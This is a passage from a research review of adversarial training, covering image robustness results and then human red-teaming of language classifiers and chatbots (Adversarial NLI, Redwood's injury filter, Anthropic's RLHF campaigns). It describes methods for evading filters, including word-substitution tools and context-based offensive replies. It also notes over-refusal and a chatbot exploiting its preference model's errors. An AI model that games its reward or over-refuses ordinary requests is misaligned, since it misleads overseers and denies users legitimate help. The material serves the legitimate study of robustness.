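No cleverer classifier can have both advantages. Consider an attacked example whose strong feature is right and whose weak features the attacker has reversed. It looks exactly like a clean example of the opposite label whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Any classifier that gets one of them right must get the other wrong. The attacked kind makes up 95% of attacked examples and the clean kind only 5% of clean ones, so each percentage point of clean error buys at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p,

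$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{clean error}$$

On this task, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the task itself makes clean and robust accuracy conflict.

The weak point of the argument is whether photographs are like this. People seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly, which suggests that a classifier could too. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile patterns that people ignore. Even if a classifier can be both accurate and robust, today's networks may get part of their accuracy from such patterns, and would lose that part when adversarial training stops them from using the patterns. In their experiments with digits, which fit this account, an ordinary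 linear classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely predicted the label, while a robust one ignored them. The proof shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but the size of the conflict for real pictures has to be measured.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off

If robustness costs accuracy, a developer will want to decide how much to pay. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two groups. Some pictures are misclassified even when clean. Others are right when clean but lie so close to a boundary between labels that an allowed change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, gives each group its own term in the loss:

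$$L\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{x'} L\big(f(x),\, f(x')\big)$$

Here f(x) is the network's output for the clean picture, and x′ is a version of the picture changed within the limit. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how far an attack can move the output away from what it was for the clean picture, whether or not that output was correct. The number β sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it worked like a dial:

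| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Zhang and colleagues reached 56.6% robust accuracy and 84.9% clean accuracy with TRADES, using a wider network and β = 6. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 47.0% and 87.3% in the same comparison, so TRADES appeared to raise robust accuracy by almost ten points and lower clean accuracy by about two. Part of the gain in robustness later turned out to come from something other than TRADES.

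### The need for more data

A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network can classify its training pictures almost perfectly under attack. But in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured only 47% accuracy on new pictures under attack, compared with about 87% without an attack.

Schmidt and colleagues explained how this can happen with another artificial task, in which each of two classes is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. They chose the spread of the clouds so that a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. To get the same accuracy when an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to ε, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, whose square root is about 55, so if the result carried over, robust learning could need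 dozens of times as much data. The digits are again an easier case, because their pixels are nearly black and white. For such data, Schmidt and colleagues showed that a classifier that first rounds each value needs hardly any extra examples.

If a lack of data is the main limit, extra pictures should help, even without labels. The second term in TRADES does not contain the correct answer y, so a developer can compute it for any picture. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) takes this further by training on unlabelled pictures, with the answers of an ordinary, accurate network as their labels. The robust network then learns to match the accurate network's answers and to keep its own answers stable under attack.

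Wang, Pang and colleagues later took the extra pictures from diffusion models, programs that learn to make new images resembling a given collection. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that their 2023 network scored 70.7% on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, compared with 43.2% for the fast one-step method of Wong and colleagues. The 2023 network was also much larger, so the difference is not due to the data alone.

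More training data does not always narrow the gap in clean accuracy between adversarially trained and ordinary networks, because ordinary networks improve with data too. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports an earlier proof that extra data can widen the gap, and finds that more data can even lower a robust model's clean accuracy.

### Robust overfitting

With limited data, it also matters when training stops. Ordinary networks usually improve on new pictures, or at least get no worse, as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks get much worse. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on test pictures peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the program first reduced the size of its weight steps. It then fell to 48.6% by the end,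 while the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. On ImageNet with a limit of 4, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this robust overfitting sets in gradually, also affects multi-step training, and shows up only on new pictures. Catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness on the training pictures too.

Rice and colleagues got 56.8% from plain PGD training when they kept the network from its best point in training, as good as the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. When they ran TRADES to the end, it fell to 49.4%. Much of its apparent advantage had come from stopping at the right moment, and they found the same for nearly all the improvements on PGD training proposed by then. They picked the best point by looking at the test pictures, which raises the scores a little, but the reported TRADES result depended on the same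 practice. None of the standard remedies for overfitting did better than stopping early. Extra unlabelled pictures sometimes did, though the results varied greatly from one pass over the data to the next.

### Meeting a different kind of change

All these results assume that the attacker changes every pixel slightly. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, also tested other kinds of change. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on changes of up to 4 per pixel value, and it had 71.0% robust accuracy against such changes. Robust accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each picture, between these small changes and changes concentrated in a few places, with a total budget large enough to turn about eight pixel values from black to white. It fell to 8.7% when the alternative was to rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees and shift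 it by up to three pixels. A network trained only on rotations and shifts had no robustness to small pixel changes.

The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues helps to explain this. The strong feature withstands an attack that shifts every feature slightly, but an attacker allowed a total change of 2 can flip it from +1 to −1. The same total change, spread over 10,000 weak features, moves their average by only 0.0002, whereas shifting them all slightly reverses the average's sign. A classifier must therefore rely on different features to resist each attack, and Tramèr and Boneh proved that in this task no classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two attacks, can be better than guessing.

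Defending against two kinds of attack at once is easier with real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh ran both kinds on every training picture and trained on whichever did more damage. The resulting networks were 61.1% accurate when the attacker could choose between small changes and concentrated ones, and 65.7% accurate when the choice was between small changes and rotations. These scores were typically five to ten points lower than those of networks trained and tested on a single kind of attack. The attack step also takes more computation with each kind of change added.

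On digits, training on three kinds of change worked poorly, leaving about 50% robust accuracy. This was partly due to gradient masking, which researchers had thought PGD training avoided. The network learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. Small changes could not lift a dark pixel over that threshold, but concentrated changes could. Because the gradient is zero until the pixel crosses the threshold, attacks that follow the gradient never found these concentrated changes, while attacks that used no gradients did.

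Training a network on certain kinds of change to an image does not prepare it for changes left out of training. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on both rotations and pixel changes, then attacked it with a partial rotation combined with partial pixel changes. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. They also cite Kang and colleagues, who found that the robustness of ImageNet networks to one kind of change did not carry over to others. The problem remains, and *Auto-ART* recommends testing with several kinds of change because a good score on one can hide a failure on another.

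### Testing by attack and by proof

Published scores were often too high even for a single kind of change. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks introduced in 2020, made this easy to check. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), its designers ran it on 49 published defences and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight.

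A stronger attack could still lower any of these scores. Certified defences avoid that risk by proving that no change within the limit alters the label of a given picture. One method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. If the winning label leads by enough, no small change can overturn the result. The guarantees are weak, however. In 2019, according to Shafahi and colleagues, the first certified defence for ImageNet guaranteed about 12% accuracy for changes roughly equivalent to a limit of 2, where free training reached 43% against PGD. Researchers can also use proofs to check an adversarially trained network if it is small. Wong and colleagues did this for a digit network trained on the one-step attack, and proved 96.8% robust accuracy for a limit of 0.1 on a 0 to 1 brightness scale. Accuracy against PGD had been 97.5%, so the attack had missed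 very little. The calculation would have taken too long for larger networks.

### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on submitted networks and publishes the results along with their clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 adversarially trained networks on it. The best entries were:

| Pictures | Limit per pixel value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
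|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

All three come from 2024 work by Amini and colleagues, who modified robust networks after training. As of July 2026, the leaderboard had no entries from after 2024, so these were still its best scores, although better networks may exist that nobody has submitted. Progress has been large since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a weaker test, with 87.3% on clean pictures. Researchers have since improved both figures, despite the trade-off between them at any one time.

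Ordinary networks are still much more accurate than robust ones on clean pictures. The best ordinary network that Bunzel found for CIFAR-10 has 99.5% accuracy, while the ten most robust networks average 93.7%. For ImageNet the figures are 91.0% and 77.9%. Some of this gap exists because robust networks often use older designs. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust network was less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is more reliable because every comparison there used the same design, while more than half of those for CIFAR-10 used a similar one. The robust network was more accurate in only two matched comparisons on the whole leaderboard, each time by less than half a point.

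### How far larger networks could go

Most of the gains since 2018 came with bigger networks and more data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how long that can continue. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of various sizes on synthetic images of varying quantity and quality, then fitted formulas for how robust accuracy depends on each. The formulas showed that earlier record-holders had divided computing inefficiently between network size and data. With a better division, the team reached about 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record.

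The same formulas predicted that more computing would bring smaller and smaller gains in robust accuracy, which would level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Researchers had chosen the limit of 8 on the assumption that attacks within it would not change the right answer. For a minority of these small, blurry photographs they do, and a classifier that keeps to the original label is then wrong.

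## 2016 to 2022: From images to text, with people as the attackers

A small change to a picture only occasionally changes the right answer, but changing a single word in a text can do so. Words also can't be changed by small amounts, so PGD training did not carry over to language. Researchers first tried attacking the numbers inside the network instead of the words, and then adding text instead of altering it. From 2019, several teams had people attack their models, then trained the models on the attacks those people found. These attacks were more varied than any program could produce at the time, but people were far too slow to replace PGD.

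### How text breaks the four conditions

PGD relies on changing each pixel slightly, which has no equivalent for words. A network receives each word as a long list of zeros with a single 1 marking the word's place in a fixed vocabulary. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) points out that such a list cannot change by a tiny amount. The attacker has to swap whole words and run the network again to see the effect.

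A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens, far too many to try them all. But the size of the space is only part of the problem, because images have even more possibilities. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and within a limit of 8 most of them can take 17 whole-number values, which gives up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed versions of one picture. PGD can still find a damaging version in a few gradient steps because the loss changes fairly smoothly from one version to the next, which it doesn't do between strings of words.

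The size limit also loses its purpose with text. For images, it defined the allowed changes and kept the original label correct. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, compare "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". The sentences differ by only two words but make different claims, while a complete rewording may preserve the meaning. Jia and Liang considered using automatic paraphrases as attacks but decided against it because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. A program that could reliably identify which edits preserve the answer would need to understand the text better than the model under attack.

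The right answer is even harder to determine when the output is open-ended. A picture of a cat has one correct label, but a story can continue in countless acceptable and unacceptable ways. Someone has to read the model's output to tell whether an attack succeeded and, if it did, decide what the model should have written instead.

Finally, the attacks used in training are less likely to resemble those later used against the model. Without a limit on the size of changes, an attacker who finds one kind of rewording blocked can try another.

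### Small changes to embeddings

Miyato and colleagues avoided the problem of discrete words by attacking the embeddings, whose numbers can change by any amount. If s is the sequence of embeddings for a whole text, the attack adds the change

$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_{s}\, L(\theta, s, y)$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. Dividing g by its length and multiplying by ε gives a change of total length ε in the direction that increases the loss fastest. This is a one-step continuous attack, and it requires one extra gradient calculation, as it does for images.

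The network learns its own embeddings, so it could reduce the loss under attack without becoming more stable, simply by making all the embeddings so large that a change of length ε is negligible. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues rescaled the embeddings to a standard spread throughout training.

Adversarial training cut a network's ordinary error rate in classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random changes to the embeddings cut it only to 7.20%. A variant that penalises any change in the network's output, whatever the correct label, reached 5.91%, because it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Adversarial training also improved the embeddings. After ordinary training, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good", because the two words appear in the same kinds of sentence. After adversarial training it was the 19th-closest, because the training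 discourages the network from letting a small change to an embedding turn praise into criticism.

None of these figures measures resistance to attack, and Miyato and colleagues did not present the method as a defence. The altered embeddings do not correspond to actual words, and an outsider presumably could not access that part of the network.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to much larger pre-trained models. The method takes several attack steps on the embeddings and, as in "free" training for images, collects the gradient for the weights at each step. But it changes the weights only once, using the average of these gradients, so the attack never works from outdated weights. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, the average score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the stronger RoBERTa-large.

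Adversarial training thus improved ordinary accuracy on text, although it usually lowers it on images. Dataset size may partly explain the difference. Adversarial training had improved the ordinary accuracy of image classifiers only when training examples were scarce, and language models are often fine-tuned on small datasets. In the experiments with RoBERTa-large, adversarial training raised the score from 67.6 to 71.1 on a grammar task with 8,500 training examples, but only from 90.2 to 90.6 on a task with 393,000.

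Zhu and colleagues describe an attacker who can alter embeddings as strictly stronger than one who can only alter text, because the first can produce inputs that no words would produce. This is true only if both attackers have the same limit on how far they can move an embedding. Replacing a word moves its embedding to that of another word, which can be well outside a limit small enough to preserve the meaning. A network may therefore withstand every change within that limit and still fail when someone rephrases the sentence. Several years passed before researchers tested continuous attacks as a way to defend language models against real prompts.

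### Training on distracting sentences

Jia and Liang found a way to attack models with real text and still know the right answer. They used a reading test in which a model receives a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and has to pick out the words in the paragraph that answer it. Their attack only added one sentence to the end of the paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but was about something else, so the right answer stayed the same. For example, a model that had correctly answered "Prague" when asked which city Tesla moved to in 1880 might instead choose the city in an added sentence about Tadakatsu.

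The attack cut the average F1 score of 16 published models from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 here measures how far an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, with 100 for a perfect match. When a model was wrong, its answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People were much harder to distract. Their score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 when the added sentence was picked at random from those that passed the checks.

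Those checks took a lot of human work. A program produced a rough sentence, five people each corrected its grammar, and three more confirmed that the result was sensible and did not contradict the right answer. Another version of the attack needed no people and added ten words of gibberish, but its search could run the model thousands of times for a single question, whereas seven-step PGD needs seven gradient calculations.

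Both versions were too expensive to run on the whole training set. For training, Jia and Liang instead used the program's rough sentences without human correction, one for each example. At first the results looked excellent:

| Test | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after training with added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Sentence added at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
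| Sentence added at the start, with different false answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of every paragraph and to reject the few false answers that the program used most. Moving the sentence to the start of the paragraph and changing those answers removed nearly all the benefit of retraining. Image networks given one-step training had similarly learned to recognise the pattern of the attack.

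The program made its training sentences without using the model, so this was training on a fixed list of attacks. Once the model began ignoring the last sentence, proper adversarial training would have put the next adversarial sentence somewhere else. Adversarial training needs new attacks at every step, which Jia and Liang considered feasible for images but infeasible wherever only slower attacks exist.

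### Build it, break it, fix it

People can invent new attacks when the old ones stop working, and they can usually tell whether a change has altered the meaning. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, used paid online workers to attack a classifier for offensive messages, in the following loop:

1. Train a classifier on an existing collection of about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.
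2. Ask workers to write messages that they consider offensive but that the classifier marks as safe.
3. Train a new classifier on all the data so far, including the new messages.
4. Repeat with the new classifier.

Workers saw how the classifier labelled each message and had two tries to earn each of five points. From the second round, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. Each round produced 1,000 successful attacks.

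| Round | Average score out of 5 | Attack success rate per message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74.3% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 31.1% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 18.3% |

Workers also wrote different kinds of messages when they had to fool a classifier. When Dinan and colleagues asked them for offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 13% of a sample contained profanity. In the first adversarial round, none of the sampled messages did, and workers relied more on negation, figures of speech and facts about the world, such as which foods a culture finds disgusting.

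Training on these attacks helped much more than training on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. Dinan and colleagues measured this with a different F1 score, which combines the share of flagged messages that are offensive with the share of offensive messages that get flagged. On attacks from all three rounds held back for testing, the adversarially trained classifier scored 67.6 and the one trained on ordinary messages scored 41.8. On the third round alone, the scores were 59.9 and 13.7.

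However, adversarial training also made the classifier more likely to flag harmless messages, a problem similar to over-refusal in language models. Of the Wikipedia comments it flagged, 85% were offensive before adversarial training and 71% were after three rounds.

In a fourth round, the workers saw part of a conversation and had to continue it, so they could use replies that were offensive only in context. For instance, when one speaker said she loved reading, a worker replied that reading the menu doesn't count. The average score went back up to 2.89, although the workers were attacking the best classifier so far. As with image classifiers trained on one kind of change, the training gave limited protection against a wider threat model. Because the task had changed, nobody attacked the final classifier under the original rules. Its scores on held-back messages come from static attacks,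 which were written against earlier classifiers.

### Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of loop on a larger scale. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a short passage and a statement and decides whether the passage makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A writer received a passage and one of these labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each try and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds.

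Two other people checked the writer's label for each statement that appeared to fool the model, and a third settled disagreements. In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of statements, but the checkers confirmed the writer's label in cases making up only 18.3% of all statements. In the next two rounds, about half of the apparent successes failed the check.

| Round | Confirmed attack success rate per statement | Average tries | Average time per confirmed success |
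|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 3.4 | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 | 8.1% | 6.4 | 5.9 minutes |
| 3 | 8.6% | 6.4 | 4.7 minutes |

The first round used a BERT model. The second used several copies of the stronger RoBERTa, trained on the first round's statements as well as other data, so part of the improvement came from a better starting model. The third added the second round's statements to the training data but drew passages from more varied sources, including news, fiction and court transcripts. On Wikipedia passages, which every round used, the success rate fell to 6.9%.

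In each new round, people still found many failures that the earlier training had not fixed. After training on the first two rounds, RoBERTa was right on 71.2% of the first round's test statements and 44.3% of the second's, but only 20.4% of the third's. Random guessing would give 33%. The third score is low partly because the test contains only statements that had fooled this kind of model. Training on the third round raised it to 44.4%, which is a fairer measure of how much the model learned but still poor.

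Unlike the classifier for offensive messages, these models lost no accuracy on ordinary tests. RoBERTa's accuracy on two older collections stayed at about 92.6% and 91%. Nie and colleagues also replaced some of the ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data written by people. Accuracy on the older collections hardly changed, while accuracy on the new one rose by 9.4 to 27.5 percentage points, depending on the round and on how much ordinary data they replaced.

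They were also slow to collect. Over the three rounds, writers produced about 16,000 confirmed successes at an average of 4.7 minutes each, or roughly 1,300 hours of writing, not counting the checkers' time. Nie and colleagues expected the method to work for other classification tasks but were less sure how to apply it to models that generate text.

### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned to adversarial training out of concern about future AI systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic. A lower average error rate would not be enough for such systems. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to nearly eliminate one kind of failure in a setting simple enough to make searching for it practical.

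The system read three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth in which nobody was injured. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, including illness and death. The researchers chose this rule because ordinary people can apply it, although characters can get hurt in many ways.

They also avoided the problem of open-ended output by applying adversarial training only to a classifier with two possible answers. A separate model, the generator, wrote the sentences. The classifier, a smaller model with 304 million weights, read the story and the new sentence and estimated the probability that the sentence introduced an injury. If the probability was above a threshold, the system rejected the sentence and the generator tried again, up to 100 times.

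Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 snippets of fan fiction, each consisting of three sentences and a continuation, which contractors had labelled. Then they attacked it in three ways, labelling the results and training a new classifier each time:

- Contractors wrote snippets that described an injury but got a score below 5% from the classifier. This gave 1,492 training snippets.
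- GPT-3, a large language model, paraphrased the contractors' snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. This gave 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with the help of a special tool, which gave another 4,904.

The tool gave contractors some of the guidance that PGD gets from gradients. It highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ranked by how much they would lower the score. The contractor then chose one and made sure the story still contained an injury.

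Even for such a simple rule, people often disagreed about the attacks. Labellers judged that only 46% of the contractors' first 1,492 snippets involved injury, although contractors were supposed to submit only snippets that did. In the final tests, two labellers disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary snippets but 10.2% of adversarial ones. Attackers who must fool a classifier while staying within a definition tend to produce borderline cases, where the right answer is least certain.

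### What three rounds of attacks achieved

To measure robustness, Ziegler and colleagues timed contractors as they attacked the classifiers, which now used a much stricter threshold. The contractors did not know which classifier they were facing. These are the average times to find one adversarial example:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
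| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time in both cases. The later classifiers also caught most of the attacks that had fooled the earlier ones. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so the training had created few new weaknesses.

The successful attacks also became somewhat milder. In the worst sampled attack on the original classifier, the text revealed that a character had just lost his only hand, while the worst on the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died earlier. This is weak evidence because it relies on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier.

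But a person with the tool could still defeat the final classifier in less than half an hour. The classifier had been trained on both kinds of attack used in the test, with and without the tool, so other kinds might have been easier.

The failure rate on ordinary text hardly changed. Among 100,033 new snippets that nobody had designed to fool the classifier, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the complete system would let through an injury about 0.003% of the time before adversarial training and 0.002% after it. With so few failures, this difference could easily be due to chance.

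Without any filter, about 2.4% of continuations contained injuries, so the system had become far more reliable. But nearly all of that improvement came from the strict threshold. The classifier rejected a sentence if it estimated even a 0.2% chance of injury, and so rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This did little harm to a story generator, which could write another sentence, and human judges rated the filtered stories almost as highly as unfiltered ones. A system that has to answer a particular question may have no equally good alternative, and Ziegler and colleagues left open whether such a threshold would work for other tasks.

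They also tried to replace the contractors with a language model trained to write attacks. Training it required a reward for successful attacks, but no program could determine whether a snippet really contained an injury. The team trained two classifiers on different data and rewarded the attacker when they gave very different answers, assuming that one of them must be wrong. Often the mistake was a false alarm by one classifier rather than an injury the other had missed, and the attacker kept producing similar snippets.

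A more general reason for doubt was that if the attacking model could reliably recognise injuries that the classifier missed, developers could use that ability to build a better classifier. PGD avoids this problem because each picture comes with its correct label, so the attack only needs to find where the network's output differs from that label.

### The team's later assessment

The Redwood team later concluded that they had fallen well short of their goal of a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced text containing an injury. They regretted the positive tone of their first announcement of the results. One of them used the tool for about 40 minutes and produced a snippet in which a character dies suddenly and graphically. The final classifier gave the snippet a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass.

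The classifier had not properly learned even the kind of attack it was trained on. The team had kept some of the snippets that contractors wrote with the tool for validation. Most of these contained injuries, but the classifier put the chance of injury below 50% for more than 99% of the snippets. The strict threshold had hidden this failure. The team thought the model was too small to learn much from a few thousand difficult examples.

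They also blamed how they had collected the attacks. They had told contractors to get the lowest possible score while keeping an injury in the story, and the easiest way to do that was to make the injury vague, so the training data contained few flagrant cases and the classifier could still fail on them.

The team had also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool. Many contractors found a simple trick and reused it because it kept working. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of these particular attacks, much as the reading model had learned to ignore the last sentence. With frequent updates, each trick would have stopped working soon after contractors found it, and they would have had to find new ones. PGD training forces this automatically because it searches for attacks again after every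 change to the weights.

The team also worried that the classifier could let an injury through simply because it did not understand the story. A larger model might then have improved every measurement without revealing much about adversarial training. They would have preferred a task in which only a capable model could cause the harm.

Redwood's team did not regard the project as proof that the method fails, since better choices might have produced better results. Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, agreed that Adversarial NLI and similar work by Meta were the right comparison. He wrote that the one Meta classifier he had tried seemed much less robust than Redwood's, though he had not run a controlled test. For its next experiments, the team chose simple tasks whose answers a program could check, so that it would no longer have to wait for people.

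### The cost in working hours

A rough calculation shows how far human attackers were from replacing PGD. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and a long training run makes 200 passes over them. With a fresh attack on every picture in every pass, this comes to

$$50{,}000 \times 200 = 10{,}000{,}000 \text{ attacks}$$

If a person needed half an hour for each adversarial example, close to the 26 minutes that Redwood's contractors needed with their tool, 10 million examples would take 5 million hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 2,500 person-years for one training run. The writers for Adversarial NLI were faster, at 4.7 minutes per confirmed success, but at that rate the work would still take about 390 person-years. The original PGD training on CIFAR-10 took a computer a little over 80 hours.

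A developer would not need to copy the image procedure so literally. Pre-trained language models need far fewer examples than a network that starts with random weights, and each human attack can be reused in many passes over the data. Redwood's contractors wrote only about 6,400 of the snippets used in training. But reusing attacks gives up the fresh search for attacks that made PGD training work, and the Redwood team later counted making too few updates among their main mistakes. Language models also have many more ways to fail than a classifier with ten labels, so they may need more attacks.

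Human attacks also take longer as the model improves, whereas PGD needs the same amount of computation however robust the network is. Another 5,000 attacks on Redwood's final classifier, at 26 minutes each, would have taken about 2,200 hours. If training on them had doubled the time per attack again, the next 5,000 would have taken about 4,300 hours.

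## 2022 to 2023: Red-teaming as a substitute

Human attackers were too slow to write a new attack for every training step, but they could write tens of thousands in total. So from 2022, the leading developers of language models ran campaigns, separate from training, in which people tried to make a model misbehave. They then fine-tuned later models on the transcripts. They called this red-teaming, a term that *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces to US military simulations of Soviet threats in the 1960s.

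### From campaign to fine-tuning

An early and detailed account came from the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, hired people through online work platforms and trained a chatbot in these steps:

1. A worker chats with the model and tries to get it to use abusive language or to help with a harmful plan, such as a bank robbery.
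2. At each turn the model offers two replies. The worker picks the more harmful one, and the conversation continues from there.
3. The developer trains a preference model, a separate network that gives each reply a score, to score the less harmful reply higher.
4. Workers also ask the model for ordinary help and pick the more helpful reply. These comparisons train the same preference model.
5. The chatbot answers prompts from both collections, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely.

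This method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores have a definite meaning. If replies A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the predicted probability that a person would judge A the better reply is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

so a lead of two points means that A should win about 88% of the time.

The pipeline can handle open-ended prompts, which have no single correct answer, because workers only have to choose between two replies. But the preference model then takes the place of the correct answer, and it is less reliable than the label on a picture. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Reinforcement learning can also exploit the preference model's mistakes. Bai and colleagues trained two preference models on separate halves of the data, used one to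 train the chatbot and kept the other as a check. The two gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples, but after that the one used in training gave higher scores, so part of the apparent improvement was not real.

The chatbot also learned much more from the comparisons about what to avoid than about what to do. Because workers always continued from the worse reply, the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. A flat refusal scored well and was easy to learn. Some early versions over-refused, recommending therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and advised others to have workers pick the best reply instead of the worst.

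### How this differs from adversarial training

In simplified form, the last step of the pipeline chooses the weights θ to achieve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{r\sim \pi_\theta(x_i)}\big[R(x_i, r)\big]$$

Here x₁ to x_N are the collected prompts, r is a reply that the model with weights θ gives to a prompt, and R is the preference model's score. The model generates new replies throughout training, but the prompts stay the same. Unlike the min-max objective, this one contains no attacker that adapts to changes in the weights.

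The attacks also targeted earlier models. Of about 44,000 red-team comparisons, 42,000 came from conversations with the model before any RLHF, and the other 2,000 came from a version that wrote several replies and kept the ones with the best scores. None came from a model trained with RLHF, which is the kind of model the data was used to produce.

Anthropic could have collected newer attacks. For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues retrained the chatbot roughly once a week and gathered 22,000 comparisons from the updated versions, but all of these concerned helpfulness. When the team trained two chatbots on equal amounts of data, workers preferred the one whose data came partly from updated models. The team did not run the same experiment with attacks.

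Red-teaming also produced far fewer attacks than image work did. A conversation typically gave four comparisons, so the 44,000 comparisons came from about 11,000 conversations. A long PGD training run on CIFAR-10 generates 10 million attacks, or about 900 for each of those conversations. PGD also searches for the most damaging change, whereas a paid worker can stop at any attack that works.

### What 324 attackers found

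*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 workers in the United States made 38,961 attacks in Anthropic's campaign, and that about 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of them. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, which took half an hour or less. At those rates, all the attacks together would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000 and taken less than 4,000 hours.

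The workers attacked four types of model without knowing which one they faced. Each type came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights.

| Type of model | Protection | Harder to attack at larger sizes? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | No |
| Prompted | 14 sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant | No |
| Rejection sampling | Writes 16 replies and offers the two with the best preference-model scores | No, but the hardest to attack overall |
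| RLHF | Reinforcement learning against the preference model | Yes |

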